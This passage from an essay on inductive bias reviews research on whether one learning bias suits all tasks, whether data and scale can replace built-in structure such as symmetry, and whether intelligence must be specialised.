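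The way researchers select problems makes it harder to judge how much of nature is learnable. According to Hassabis and Manyika, DeepMind looks for scientific problems with a huge space of possible solutions, a clear objective, and enough data or a good simulator. Repeated success on such problems is strong evidence that nature contains many learnable systems, but much weaker evidence about whether systems that don't meet these criteria are learnable.

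## Whether one bias suits every kind of task

If a preference for simplicity is enough, one learner should do well on nearly every task people care about, but if no learner is universal, a bias that helps with one kind of task should often hurt with another. Researchers have tested these predictions by measuring how much bias different tasks need and by applying a bias fitted to one task to a different task.

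### How many bits of bias a task needs

*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines the bias a task needs as the negative base-2 logarithm of a probability. This is the probability that a hypothesis picked at random from all those that fit the training data reaches a chosen accuracy on new cases. If it is one in 1,024, the task needs 10 bits of bias.

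In the puzzle with seven yes-or-no inputs and 128 cases, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the 64 training examples. If the answer must be perfect, only one of these functions qualifies, and the task needs 64 bits of bias. If up to six mistakes are acceptable, about 83 million functions qualify, and the task needs about 38 bits. Each extra input doubles the number of cases, so with twenty inputs and the same 64 examples, a perfect answer needs more than a million bits.

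Continuous inputs behave similarly. Suppose a learner must distinguish 100 values along each of two dimensions, which gives 10,000 combinations. Distinguishing 200 values along each raises this to 40,000, while adding a third dimension instead raises it to a million. Boopathy and colleagues find that the required bias grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which the data vary, but only polynomially with the detail in each. More training data reduces the required bias slowly, because without a strong bias each example helps only with cases very close to it.

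Their estimates for standard datasets are about 10¹⁶ bits for handwritten digits, 10³² for the CIFAR-10 photographs and 10⁴¹ for ImageNet. The highest figure, about 10¹⁴⁵, is for Omniglot, where a learner sees one example of each of 20 unfamiliar handwritten characters and must then recognise new examples. The characters are much simpler than photographs, but the learner has to handle 20 images at once, so its input varies along many more dimensions. The figures are upper bounds based on rough approximations, and the researchers wanted to capture trends more than exact values.

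A follow-up by Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, estimates the quantity directly. The researchers draw many hypotheses from a chosen family, fit them to the training data and record their errors on new cases. They then fit a curve to these errors and extrapolate to the rare hypotheses that would reach the target. The answer depends on the family:

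| Task | Upper bound from 2023 (bits) | Estimate for a broad family of smooth functions | Estimate for neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 4 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 2 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The later tests used five Omniglot characters at a time and a slightly different pendulum task, so the columns are not fully comparable in those rows. For the digits, 37.6 bits means that about one in 200 billion trained networks would reach the target. Nobody could train that many, so the estimates depend heavily on the extrapolation.

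Choosing a neural network supplies about 98% of the bias needed for the digits and 88% of that needed for CIFAR-10, which fits the idea that networks have a widely useful bias. For Omniglot, it supplies only a third. The researchers explain that plain networks, unlike methods designed for learning from a few examples, do not assume that a new image relates to its label in the same way that the example images relate to theirs.

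A bias that supplies many bits can be short to state. In the seven-input puzzle, the rule "the answer depends only on the first input" fits in one line but leaves only four of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. When the rule is true, it easily supplies the 64 bits. The measure also doesn't show whether two tasks need the same bias. Two tasks that each need 300 bits might need the same assumption or opposite ones.

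### Transformers tuned to one task

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether one bias suits every kind of task by fitting a bias to one task and then trying it on others. Most operations in a transformer are linear, meaning they only multiply and add. Much of its power comes from two non-linear steps, GeLU and softmax. GeLU is a fixed curve that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. Softmax turns scores into weights that determine how much each position in a text draws on the others. The researchers replaced both with splines, here curves made of straight segments. Training can move the corners between segments, so a spline can become a step, a wave or a straight line.

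The experiments had two stages. In the first, the researchers trained a transformer's weights and its curves together on one dataset, but reserved part of the data, such as a fifth, for training the curves alone. They also trained several networks at once, with different random starting weights but shared curves. Both measures kept the curves from adapting to the quirks of a single network. In the second stage, they froze the curves, making them a fixed part of the architecture like convolution in a vision network, then threw away the weights and trained new networks from scratch.

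The researchers first tried eight small algorithmic tasks, including adding four-digit numbers, checking brackets, copying sequences and nested arithmetic such as (2 − (6 − 1)) × 3, where the answer is the remainder after division by 7. Networks with tuned curves learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast as a standard transformer, even though the standard transformer used the highest learning rate at which it trained stably. On nested arithmetic, the standard transformer fitted its training examples but still made mistakes on new ones, and the tuned curves fixed this. On several tasks, the tuned curves also made the results depend much less on the random starting weights.

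Copying was harder. A standard transformer trained on sequences of up to ten symbols failed completely on longer ones. Changing how it encoded positions helped somewhat, and tuning that version's curves helped further, but accuracy still fell as the sequences grew.

The researchers then trained networks on each task with curves tuned for another. The benefits rarely carried over, and when they did, it was mostly between closely related tasks, such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits written backwards. Many of the tuned networks did worse than a standard transformer. Training stopped after a fixed number of steps, so some of these networks may have been able to learn the new task with more training.

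The results for language were quite different. The team used children's stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia, and Java and Python code. On the stories, tuning changed the share of correctly predicted tokens (words or pieces of words) by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points, depending on network size. Nearly all the benefit came from replacing GeLU, since learned substitutes for softmax were no better than the original. Code benefited more than English, perhaps because it is more systematic. These small gains mostly carried over between datasets, including from English to code.

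So the standard transformer seems close to a good design for text and code, and much further from one for arithmetic. Teney and colleagues conclude that the results challenge the idea that one architecture is best for a vast range of tasks. But they tuned each set of curves for a single task, and the training didn't penalise it for getting worse at the others. They have not yet tuned one set on several tasks together, and they leave open whether specialising has to reduce generality. Their networks were also tiny compared with current language models.

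### A short rule that is hard to learn

A lamp that lights when an odd number of switches are on follows a parity rule. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) studied a version in which only half of the switches count and the learner must find out which. With 16 switches there are 12,870 possible sets of eight, so specifying the right one takes only about 14 bits.

Parity is nonetheless hard for networks to learn. Flipping any switch that counts always reverses the answer, whereas networks tend to favour functions that change little when one input changes. Partial knowledge is also useless, as it was with the lamp. Training normally improves a network through many small steps that each reduce its error slightly, but hardly any small step reduces the error on parity. Theorists have proved that methods relying on averages over the data need exponentially more queries as the size of the parity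 grows.

A method designed for parity can usually solve the same problem from about twenty examples. It treats each example as a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and solves for all 16 switches. The method fails if some of the labels are wrong, because the equations then contradict one another.

Paren compared a small transformer with a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Both learned the 16-switch rule from 8,000 examples, which covered at most about an eighth of the 65,536 possible settings, and applied it correctly to new cases. Both networks therefore have some bias towards parity over memorisation.

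With ten times as many examples, the perceptron learned a rule with 22 switches in the same number of training steps, but the transformer got worse. Given unlimited fresh examples, the transformer could not learn rules with more than ten switches, because it trained too slowly to fit even its training examples in the steps available. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned a rule with 20 switches.

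The ranking reversed when some of the labels were wrong. The transformer could often still find a small parity rule, but the perceptron tended to memorise the errors. A strong preference for simple functions therefore helped with noisy data but hurt with large parities. However, the transformer also had about 35 times as many weights, a lower learning rate and extra safeguards against memorisation, so architecture may explain only part of the difference.

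In another test, the data contained five easy clues, each right 60% of the time, and one parity rule that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both networks generally failed to use the parity rule if it involved ten or more switches.

### When a network gives up a shortcut

A shortcut is a clue that is easy to learn but unreliable outside the training data. For example, a network that separates water birds from land birds may rely on water in the background and then misclassify a duck on a lawn.

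*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains when a network will switch to a better rule. It treats learning as a search for the shortest total description of the training labels. With N examples, that total is L + cN bits, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and c is the average number of bits per label needed to correct its predictions.

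Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to state and 0.5 bits per label to correct its errors. A rule based on the bird's shape takes 1,000 bits to state and 0.2 bits per label to correct. A third rule also uses subtle signs of where each photograph was taken, because some places have far more water birds than others. It takes 10,000 bits to state and 0.1 bits per label to correct.

| Rule | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 10,000 examples | Total for 200,000 examples |
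|---|---|---|---|
| Background | **600** | 5,100 | 100,100 |
| Shape | 1,200 | **3,000** | 41,000 |
| Shape and signs of place | 10,100 | 11,000 | **30,000** |

With up to 3,000 examples, the shortest description uses the background. Between 3,000 and 90,000 it uses shape, and beyond that it uses signs of place. As the data grows, the learner first becomes more reliable in new places, because it stops using the background, and then less reliable, because it comes to depend on facts about particular places.

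Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to sort handwritten digits into small and large. They coloured the digits to provide an easy but unreliable clue. In other experiments they added small watermarks, which predicted the answer well but only for a network that had learned many separate patterns. They calculated the dataset sizes at which the best description would switch from one clue to another, then checked which clue networks relied on when trained on different amounts of data. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks needed less data to switch from colour to digit shape when the colours were less reliable, and more data to switch from shape to watermarks when there were more watermark patterns. The networks switched gradually, however, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

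This is good evidence that one trade-off governs which clues these networks use, and it helps the case for a general simplicity bias. But the researchers could not measure a rule's length directly, so they estimated it from how quickly a network learned the rule. "Simple" here means easy for that kind of network to learn. A 16-switch parity rule is short for a person who can list the switches, but by this measure it would be long for a transformer. Two learners could therefore both follow the trade-off exactly and still prefer different rules.

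### Planets without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits well has acquired a bias towards Newton's laws. They started from the no-free-lunch theorem and developed a method called an inductive bias probe. They gave a network a little data and watched how it extrapolated to find out which functions it suits.

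The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. The researchers therefore made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of these quantities, and briefly trained copies of the network on each. A network with a Newtonian bias would give similar answers for systems in similar states, but this one often didn't, and it often gave similar answers for systems in very different states.

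They also trained it to predict gravitational forces, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one law, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

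The probe gave a similar result for the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves usually predicted legal ones, but when the researchers adapted these networks to new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This bias suits predicting legal moves but not counting pieces. Networks with better scores on the probe also did better on new tasks that depended on the board.

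A reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), *From Kepler to Newton*, traces the failure with planets to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so before training the network had no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the positions during training, which trained the network to recover from its own small errors. They also varied how many past positions the network received, and looked inside it for quantities that matched either Newton's forces or the dimensions of Kepler's ellipses.

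| Past positions visible | Match with forces (R²) | Match with ellipses (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions a short time apart give a planet's location and velocity, which is all a Newtonian calculation needs here. With a hundred positions, the network can fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it. Fitting ellipses gave better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. The bias that suits this data therefore depends on whether the aim is to forecast orbits or to discover forces.

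The reply does not fully answer the original criticism, because finding forces inside a network does not show that the network would use them on a new task. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that a network trained on random taxi routes had an accurate internal map of Manhattan, but that the map did not by itself explain how well the network could navigate. Good behaviour does not show that a system's internal model is accurate either. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found agents that earned high rewards on simple control tasks even though their internal forecasts were badly wrong after a few steps.

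Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and added physics in other ways. In one version, they trained the network to predict each planet's next position and estimate its angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The average squared error of its forecasts fell from 1.08 to 0.14, in units based on the Earth's distance from the Sun, although the original version's results varied widely between runs. Another version predicted movements relative to the star and had an error of 0.20, which fell to 0.06 when the geometry of pairs of bodies was built in.

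Combining these improvements could increase the error. A training objective that linked changes in the network's internal state to each planet's movement reduced the error of the relative version from 0.20 to 0.14. When the researchers added it to the version with pairwise geometry, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.14. Yet on very elongated orbits and much longer forecasts, the relative version with this objective did best. Even for a single law of physics, how much a bias helped depended on the network's other biases and on which orbits the researchers tested.

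### Counting the biases

Defenders of a single bias can point out that the clearest failures come from artificial puzzles, while English and code benefited from nearly the same curves. Opponents can reply that addition and gravity are not obscure, and that networks learned both better when someone gave them assumptions suited to the task.

These two points leave open whether one learner could hold all the necessary assumptions. A learner could train a network with each of the eight sets of curves that Teney and colleagues tuned for algorithmic tasks, and give more weight to whichever predicted best. By the bound for mixtures, its total loss would exceed that of the best network by at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits, but it would need about eight times the computation of training one network. With a million sets, the extra loss would still be only about 20 bits at most, but the learner would need a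 million times the computation. Specialised biases are therefore a serious problem for a general learner only if it has to try a great many of them.

An experiment could estimate how many sets of curves a learner needs. Researchers would first tune one set on all eight tasks together, as Teney and colleagues suggest, and compare it with the eight specialised sets. If it did not come within, say, 1% of the specialised set's accuracy on every task, they would allow two sets, then three, until every task had one that did. They would then add tasks and see how the number of sets grew. If a thousand tasks needed only five sets, a learner could try them all, and the simplicity view would be nearly right in practice. If they needed hundreds, the view that no learner is universal would hold for ordinary tasks as well as contrived ones.

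The researchers would have to decide in advance how to choose the tasks, because a thousand collections of English text would favour a single shared bias, while a thousand unrelated puzzles would favour specialised ones. They would also have to repeat the test with larger networks and more data. If the specialised networks then lost their advantage, their biases would have affected only how fast they learned.

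## Whether data and scale can replace built-in biases

Most people on both sides agree that a good built-in bias helps at first, but they disagree about how long the help lasts. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that it does not last, because computing power keeps getting cheaper and methods that can use more of it eventually overtake methods that depend on what people know about a problem. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, with programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

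Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term but later holds progress back. He would build in only general methods of search and learning and leave out ideas about space, objects and symmetries. Yet he notes that successful vision networks use convolution and certain invariances, which are ideas about space.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*. People designed convolution to handle the fact that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, and he expected that making a network learn this would take many orders of magnitude more computation. He also argued that engineers who stop building in knowledge have to put their ingenuity into choosing architectures and assembling huge labelled data sets instead. His example is a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph sign. People know that stop signs are red, and they see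 a sign as red under almost any light. A network could learn this from a large enough collection of labelled pictures, but then people would have put the knowledge into the labels. A reader commented under the post that the design problem is to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, and that it is not obvious how to do this.

### Vision without convolution

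Researchers soon tested Brooks's example. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut pictures into patches, typically 16 pixels square, and fed them to an ordinary transformer, which had to learn for itself which patches were neighbours. When they trained it on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When they trained a large version on about 300 million photographs, it scored 88.6% on ImageNet, against 87.5% for a large convolutional network trained on the same photographs, and its training took about a quarter of the computation. So Brooks was wrong about the cost in computation, at least at this scale, but the transformer needed far more data. (It also had a little of the bias built in, because it processed every patch with the same weights.)

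Later work narrowed the difference by improving transformers trained on smaller datasets and convolutional networks trained on larger ones. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues trained a transformer of the same design on ImageNet alone and raised its accuracy from about 78% to 83%, largely by cropping, recolouring and blending the training pictures. It did even better when it also learned from a convolutional network's answers. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion pictures and matched the accuracy that others had reported for transformers with similar amounts of computation. Convolution no longer gave an advantage, but it had not held progress back either, contrary to what Sutton's argument would predict.

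### Slopes and starting points

Physics provides a clearer test because its symmetries are exact. If someone turns a molecule, the forces on its atoms turn with it and its energy stays the same. An equivariant network has this property from the start, while a plain network has to learn it.

As the computation C used in training grows, a network's error often falls roughly as F/C^γ, where γ determines how quickly it falls. A bias that only lowers F reduces the computation needed to reach a given error by the same factor at every scale. If the bias also raises γ, that factor grows with scale. For Sutton's lesson to hold, the network without the bias would need the larger γ, so that its error eventually falls below that of the network with the bias.

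*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one of similar design, which has symmetry built in. Both were tested on a simulation of colliding rigid objects, over a thousandfold range of computation. The equivariant transformer had about half the error at every compute budget, but symmetry had no clear effect on how quickly error fell as compute increased. The exponent describing that rate was 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, a difference within the margin of error.

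At the plain network's scaling exponent, halving its error takes about 13 times the computation. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the plain network would need seven or eight years to match the equivariant network's current error. The two fitted lines would cross at about 10²⁷ operations, but that is a hundred million times the largest budget the researchers tested, so the crossing is not a reliable prediction.

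The equivariant network's lead widened considerably with few training examples, but it disappeared when the researchers trained the plain network for thousands of passes on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the examples. The comparison of computation is also limited because it counts theoretical operations. Two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and current hardware favours plain transformers.

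### What the studies of molecules found

Chemists use neural networks to predict the energy of a set of atoms and the force on each one, which would otherwise take slow quantum calculations. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples and found that their errors fell at very different rates with scale.

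| Network | How it represents direction | Exponent γ | Extra computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Raw relative positions, with no rotational symmetry | 0.14 | 130 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.17 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.26 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed directional features that turn with the molecule | 0.40 | 6 times |

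The plain network would need about 11 million times the computation to cut its error tenfold, while eSEN would need about 300 times. Training the plain network on rotated copies, or penalising it for breaking the symmetry, left its scaling exponent at about 0.14. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that engineers should not leave a network to learn basic symmetries on its own, especially at large scale.

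The table does not fully support that conclusion, because the four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC beats EGNN although it handles only quantities that do not turn with the molecule, perhaps because each of its messages depends on four atoms at once. An earlier experiment with a network called NequIP better separates the effect of symmetry from that of other design differences. *The Inevitable Transition to Machine Learning in Quantum Chemistry* (2026) points out that the simplest version of NequIP already gives the same energy however the molecule is turned. Adding internal features that turn with the molecule still made the error fall faster as data increased. Both versions respected the symmetry, so the faster improvement came from a richer way of representing direction. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh find the size of their effect surprising, because rotation involves only three dimensions,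 while a molecule of n atoms has about 3n.

Even this advantage may come partly from model size. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gain in efficiency often disappears when researchers account for the extra weights that equivariant features add.

Other experiments support Sutton. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave an unmodified transformer only the types and coordinates of the atoms, plus overall properties such as charge. With a billion weights, it was about as accurate as a six-million-weight version of eSEN trained with the same computation, and it ran faster. It learned to attend less to distant atoms, and its attention fell off at about the distance where engineers usually cut off interactions by hand. When the researchers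 rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it almost exactly. This shows that a plain network can compete at one compute budget, but not how quickly either network improves as the budget grows.

Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) varied the scale in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*. Their network had to learn rotational symmetry in every version, but some versions included ready-made encodings of angles and distances to help it. The table shows how much the network's errors changed when they removed these encodings.

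| Weights | Training examples | Change in energy error | Change in force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | +20% | +9% |
| 85 million | 4 million | +8% | +10% |
| 35 million | 102 million | +15% | +9% |
| 85 million | 102 million | −4% | +3% |

The hints stopped mattering only when both the network and the data set were large, and the network without them ran more than three times as fast. But removing the component that lets every atom exchange information with every other raised the energy error by half, even at the largest scale. This component widens the range of functions the network can learn, as Sutton recommends, and encodes nothing specific about physics.

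Qu and colleagues still built in the rule that the order in which atoms are listed makes no difference, and they calculated forces from the energy, which guarantees that energy is conserved. They consider such properties hard to learn precisely enough. Kreiman and colleagues ran into this problem with energy conservation. When their transformer predicted forces directly, the total energy drifted during simulations, and training it to derive forces from energy fixed this.

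How precisely a network must respect a symmetry depends on what the network is used for. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) applies a strict test. Models with built-in rotational symmetry score above 0.98, mostly a perfect 1, while models that learn the symmetry score close to zero. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, examined one of the models that fail this test. Its symmetry violations were typically about a tenth the size of its total error for energy, and about a third for forces that it predicted directly. These violations hardly matter for many purposes, and more rotated examples would shrink them. Domina and colleagues recommend building in only as much structure as a task turns out to need.

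Researchers have not settled whether data and scale can replace built-in symmetry. After AlphaFold 3 predicted protein structures without built-in rotational symmetry, many researchers concluded that such symmetry made networks slower and worse, but *Zatom-1* (2026) reports that an equivariant version of its network learned faster and scored higher. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) cites evidence on both sides, including signs that exact symmetry may hinder scaling. The best-matched comparison, by Brehmer and colleagues, suggests that symmetry gives networks a lasting advantage but does not change the slope of their scaling curves. The steeper slopes measured for molecules probably come more from how the networks represent geometry than from symmetry alone.

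### Languages that no one could speak

Linguists do not agree on what a language learner needs, whereas engineers know which symmetries molecules obey. Noam Chomsky and colleagues have argued that language models lack the human bias altogether, because they learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by systematically altering English text and training a small model, GPT-2, from scratch on each version. They trained five models per language, using about as much text as a child's linguistic experience.

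Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random, in a fixed order that depended on the sentence's length, or within small windows. Others reversed all or part of each sentence. The subtlest ones moved the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural to a position four words after the verb. If SG stands for the singular ending, "She walk SG to the shop every day" becomes "She walk to the shop every SG day". Counting rules like this matter because linguists often claim that no human language has them.

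GPT-2 learned ordinary English most efficiently. Random shuffles were hardest, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences and then local shuffles, which were easier with smaller windows. Reversed sentences were only slightly harder than their control. The counting rules made little difference to overall prediction, but the models were worse at predicting where the marker would appear.

The random shuffles are weak evidence because they destroy information, so any learner would predict the shuffled text less well. The fixed shuffles are better evidence because someone who knew the rule could undo them. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learns languages more easily when nearby words help predict one another. Taiga Someya and colleagues found in 2025 that artificial languages without this property are harder for neural networks to learn.

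A preference for nearby clues differs from the preference for phrases that Chomsky's eagle sentences require. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiment doesn't compare the two kinds of rule fairly. In the control language the marker comes directly after the verb, while in the counting language it comes four words later, so distance alone could explain the result. A fairer comparison would test the counting rule against one that puts the marker at a similar distance but bases its position on phrases, for instance after the verb's object.

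Tests on more languages weakened the original finding. Xiulin Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-2 could largely distinguish twelve real languages from their altered versions, but that some altered languages were easier than some real ones. The same year, Imry Ziv and colleagues tested a wider set of languages and alterations and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the real and impossible versions equally easily. Chomsky's claim therefore seems too absolute, but GPT-2's bias also seems to match the human one only loosely. These models were all small, yet training still taught them most of the counting rule. A bias this weak could make some languages slower to learn, but it would not explain why no community speaks them.

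### Building in a bias with artificial data

If a network's own bias suits language poorly, engineers can supply a better one without changing the architecture. In *Injecting structural hints* (2023), Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky first trained a network on an artificial language with a single structural property, then on a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque. One artificial language had nested pairs of symbols, as in "( [ ] )", and another had pairs that could cross, as in "( [ ) ]". Training on crossing pairs prepared the network better, although linguists usually emphasise nesting.

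In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) asked which artificial languages help most when a model trains on them before natural language. They found that a useful one has dependencies like those of natural language and is simple enough for a transformer to compute. A model with a billion weights that started with such a language matched the accuracy of one trained only on about 1.6 billion tokens of natural text, while using a third fewer tokens in total, and did better on tests of grammar. Parts of the network that formed during the artificial training remained crucial for handling English syntax, so the benefit didn't come only from better starting weights.

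The artificial data need not resemble language. In 2024, Shiyang Zhang and colleagues trained models on elementary cellular automata. Models trained on complex rules later did better at reasoning puzzles and predicting chess moves than models trained on very simple rules. Highly chaotic rules also often helped less than complex ones. In 2025, Peter Bloem trained networks on data from random computations, much as Solomonoff's prior comes from feeding coin tosses to a universal machine. The networks then learned real data faster and generalised better.

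These results blur the distinction between building in a bias and learning one. The network learns its bias from examples, as in meta-learning, but someone chose the examples, as Brooks said of labelled pictures. The savings also come from fairly small experiments. The largest current models train on thousands of times more text than the model in Hu and colleagues' experiment, so saving half a billion tokens would be negligible for them unless the saving also grew with scale.

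### One object in a chick's life

Animals learn to see without hundreds of millions of photographs. Justin Wood and colleagues have measured how little experience a newborn visual system needs by raising chicks from hatching in chambers whose only objects appear on video screens. In a 2013 experiment, chicks spent their first week with one virtual object that turned through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous moving thing they see and stay near it, so the researchers could test recognition by seeing which screen the chicks approached. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object, often from an angle the chicks had never seen, and the other showed an unfamiliar object. Most chicks preferred the familiar object, so they could recognise it from new angles after seeing only that object.

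That ability depends on how the object moves. In 2016 Justin and Samantha Wood raised some chicks with a slowly turning object and others with a faster one. The chicks raised with the slower object recognised it from new angles, while the others tended to recognise only the views they had seen. In a 2018 experiment, chicks that saw an object's views change smoothly learned to recognise it better than chicks that saw them change abruptly. The chicks' visual system seems to rely on objects changing gradually, and it learns poorly when they do not.

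To compare chicks with machines, the researchers rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine and recorded what a chick moving around in them would see. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) reports that convolutional networks trained on these images also learned to recognise the object from new angles. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) reports the same for transformers, which lack convolution. When trained on a chick's visual experience, networks do not seem to need vastly more data than chicks do to solve this task.

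The transformers did have a bias of their own, because their training pushed them to represent pictures seen close together in time in similar ways. This amounts to assuming that objects change gradually. The chicks appear to make the same assumption, but in the transformers it is part of the learning rule and not the architecture. The comparison also slightly favours the networks, because the researchers trained a simple classifier with labelled views to find out whether a network could tell objects apart, whereas the chicks revealed their knowledge by walking towards a screen. And because the comparison covers only one narrow ability, it is little guide to how much data a chick or a network would need for others.

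### A child's hundred million words

The difference is far larger for language. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, according to Alex Warstadt and colleagues, organizers of the BabyLM competition. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, roughly 270,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

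Much of the 270,000-fold gap in data reflects what companies want models to know, rather than what a network needs to learn a language. Qwen3 had to learn over a hundred languages, computer code and a vast number of facts, which no child does. Entrants in the BabyLM competition train models on at most 100 million words, though the models may go over the same words many times. The winning entries in 2023 scored higher on the competition's tests, which cover grammar and some language understanding, than models trained on trillions of words. But Warstadt and colleagues note that language models generally still fall short of people on many tests, despite having far more data.

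Children also get information that text lacks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as Qwen3's training text. But most of the information in pictures is unpredictable detail, and children born blind learn to talk, so the number of bytes alone cannot explain the difference. Children can also point, ask questions and get answers, which lets them choose their own examples.

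Brooks takes people's ability to learn from a handful of examples as a sign that AI systems are missing something. That seems right, but we can't tell from this gap alone what they are missing. A child's advantage could come from an innate bias specific to language, from a more general one for objects and other people's intentions, or from a better way of choosing what to learn next. Even if the advantage is innate, counting the words one child hears leaves out the data that shaped it through evolution.

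A fairer comparison trains a network on a child's own experience. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues did this with 61 hours of video, and the words spoken nearby, from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network had no built-in knowledge of objects or grammar. It matched a word to the right one of four pictures about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking life, so an ordinary network can learn the meanings of some words from very little data. The experiment did not test whether the network could learn from the same recordings to put those words into sentences, which is where the argument for an innate bias is strongest.

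## Whether intelligent systems must be specialised, and whether they must resemble one another

If a learner succeeds only where its biases fit the environment, an intelligent system may have to specialise, doing well in some environments only by doing worse in others. If all successful learners have to fit the same world, they may also come to resemble one another.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

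In December 2025 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the public argument that followed. LeCun thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and that people only imagine it to be general. His example is chess. People play it badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough sequences of moves in memory, but robots still can't do things that any cat can.

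Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models come close to this. He also used the chess example to support his own view, pointing out that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the 747.

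*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because their memory, time and attention are limited. It adds that people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

A rough calculation supports their claim about the sliver. Suppose a brain stores 10¹⁵ bits, or ten for each of its 10¹⁴ connections. It then has at most 2 to the power 10¹⁵ possible states, so it can represent at most that many functions. But 60 yes-or-no inputs have about 10¹⁸ combinations, so there are about 2 to the power 10¹⁸ ways to label them. A brain could represent almost none of these, but almost all of them are patternless, so being unable to learn them matters little. Hassabis's argument requires only that the functions that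 matter be learnable, and he conjectures that the patterns found in nature are.

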